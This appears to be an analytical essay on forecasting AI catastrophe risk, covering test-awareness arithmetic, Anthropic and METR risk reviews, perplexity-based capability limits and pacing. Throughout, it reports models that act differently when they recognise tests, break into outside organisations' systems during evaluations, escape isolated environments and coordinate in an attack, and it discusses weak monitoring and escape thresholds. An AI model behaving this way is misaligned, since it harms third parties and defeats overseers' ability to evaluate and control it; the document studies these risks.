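a × r + (1 − a) × u

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of the tests it recognises (r) and 5% of those it doesn't (u). If it recognises 20% of tests, it misbehaves in 4.1% of them overall. If a later model with the same r and u recognises 80%, the figure drops to 1.4%, although the model still misbehaves 5% of the time in use, where it doesn't think it is being tested.

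The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. More good results on similar tests cannot settle the disagreement, because either cause would produce them. Settling it would require tests that the models don't recognise as tests.

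Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises Anthropic's finding that the models pursued their task recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. In such cases r could be higher than u, and the tests would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Awareness of testing therefore makes the results unreliable, but not always too optimistic.

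Training raises a similar question, since developers can train a model on only some situations and must hope that the lesson carries over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also raised the test score, but didn't improve the results of separate audits. Someone who saw only the test scores could not have told the two kinds of training apart.

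Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which show only that some training carries over.

We can therefore be highly confident that a good test score is weak evidence of good behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. We do not know how much a model's behaviour in those conditions will differ from its behaviour in tests, because that depends on how often it recognises tests and how different its new work is from its training.

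### The first operation of systems beyond human ability

No past case involves a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. First flights are the closest reference class with good records, because they also put a new system into conditions that tests could only imitate. About one in four new rockets failed on its first launch, but the losses were mostly rockets and cargo. The figure therefore suggests how often something important goes wrong at first, not how often the result is a catastrophe.

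Less capable systems have already produced surprises. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

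METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already examined the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also charted incidents in which agents had knowingly exceeded their limits, such as by breaking out of isolated test environments.

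The July incident differed slightly from the event METR had assessed, because OpenAI had started the agents itself. It was still close enough to count as an underappreciated risk rather than an unknown one. But "plausibly" doesn't specify a probability, so METR's assessment would have been just as consistent with a summer without such an incident. The incident therefore doesn't show that METR had judged the risk accurately.

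One of the four incidents at Anthropic could also have been a warning, but nobody noticed it at the time. It happened in January 2026, six months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident because the search left out some tests that had internet access. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are few for testing a search. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four known ones one time in 16.

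### What METR accepted about Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the nearest thing AI has to a probabilistic risk assessment for a rocket. It makes separate claims about misalignment that Anthropic knows of and misalignment that it might have missed. It also claims that "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

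In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but not with much of the case for it. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

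A conclusion that rests on limited ability expires as ability grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of being badly misaligned, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The risk is

0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1%

If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 5%, even if training and safeguards are no worse than before.

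Those abilities are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the results could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. Partly because the model was roughly on trend, METR judged that it probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. That part of the judgment is an outside view, and it would fail if progress left the trend. By August, Anthropic's own best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart.

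The doubt about detection weakens the "low" rating. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that the risk is high at 20%. They use a method that rates the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low and 70% of the time when it is high. After a "low" rating, the chance that the risk is high falls only to about 16%.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. If so, METR's criticisms deserve more trust than its agreement, because friendly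 reviewers are more likely to soften a criticism than to invent one.

Uncertainty about automated research remained even after METR gained greater access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on that subject. In November, after seeing extensive private data, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

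Precedent therefore supports, with moderate confidence, the forecast that the first system beyond human ability will fail in ways its developers did not expect. No reference class gives a reliable probability that such a failure would be catastrophic. A "low" risk rating for today's models doesn't give one either, because it depends mainly on limits that the new system would not have.

### Limits measured by perplexity

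If no past case is similar enough, developers could create closer precedents by advancing in small steps and studying each before taking the next. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

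Such limits need a measure of distance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were always choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

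The measure has the advantages that laboratories can fix the text in advance, the result is a single number on a continuous scale, and no one has to judge whether an answer was good. It also meets the requirement to choose features before the forecast better than most descriptions of AI ability do.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions instead of accurate predictions of text. He still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with others on the idea. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would be subject to any limit, so it has an interest in which measure is adopted.

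The TasteVal results support the first objection. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its compute multiplier rose by an estimated 38%. The confidence interval includes no gain, but the multiplier also rose steadily across the model's ordinary thinking-effort settings. None of these changes alters the model itself, so its perplexity on a fixed text stays the same.

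A model could therefore be inside the tested range for perplexity but outside it for capabilities. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a similar problem, with a deck that was both shallow and light. Laboratories could reduce this problem by checking perplexity together with a few other measures, such as the amount of reinforcement learning and success on long tasks. They would still have to agree on which measures to use before anyone knew which best predicted danger.

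### Would each step predict the next?

Anthropic has begun to slow down in a different way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

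The delay alone is unlikely to postpone dangerous capabilities by much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. A pause also creates no new comparators unless people use it to study existing models.

Two weeks is enough to find problems that show up quickly, but others take far longer. Anthropic discovered the January incident about seven months after it happened, and it overlooked a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse for 11 months. If a problem has the same chance of being found each day and takes seven months to find on average, the chance of finding it within two weeks is only about 6%.

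Even a long wait helps only if the next model resembles the last. Suppose a laboratory has completed five steps without a disaster, and there are two possibilities. Under the first, every step carries a 1% risk. Under the second, the first five carry none and the sixth carries a 50% risk, because that is when the system first becomes able to escape control. Someone who began with a 10% belief in the second possibility should now hold it at 10.5%, since five safe steps are slightly more likely if it is true. The risk of the sixth step is then

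0.105 × 50% + 0.895 × 1% = 6.1%

A forecaster who extended the safe record would put the risk at 1% or less. But safe steps before a sudden jump can't rule it out, however many there are. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in its risk report, noting that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Smaller steps reduce how far a developer overshoots such a threshold, though they don't remove it. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of ability and the developer crosses that range in ten equal steps, the first system past the threshold will overshoot it by 5% of the range on average. With 100 steps, it will overshoot by 0.5%. The smaller overshoot helps a lot if a system just past the threshold does limited and visible damage, as the swaying of the Golden Gate Bridge did, but hardly at all if the first such system can hide its abilities or do irreversible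 harm at once.

Outsiders must also be able to check the steps. In September Amodei described embedded evaluators as "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". But outsiders cannot use evidence that a company redacts as a comparison for its competitors, and a competitor that skips a step may reach the threshold first.

Someone also has to stop when a step goes badly. Critics complain that Anthropic's latest scaling policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful if a rule turns out to measure the wrong thing, as a perplexity limit might, but it also lets a company continue after a warning, as NASA did with the O-rings and the foam.
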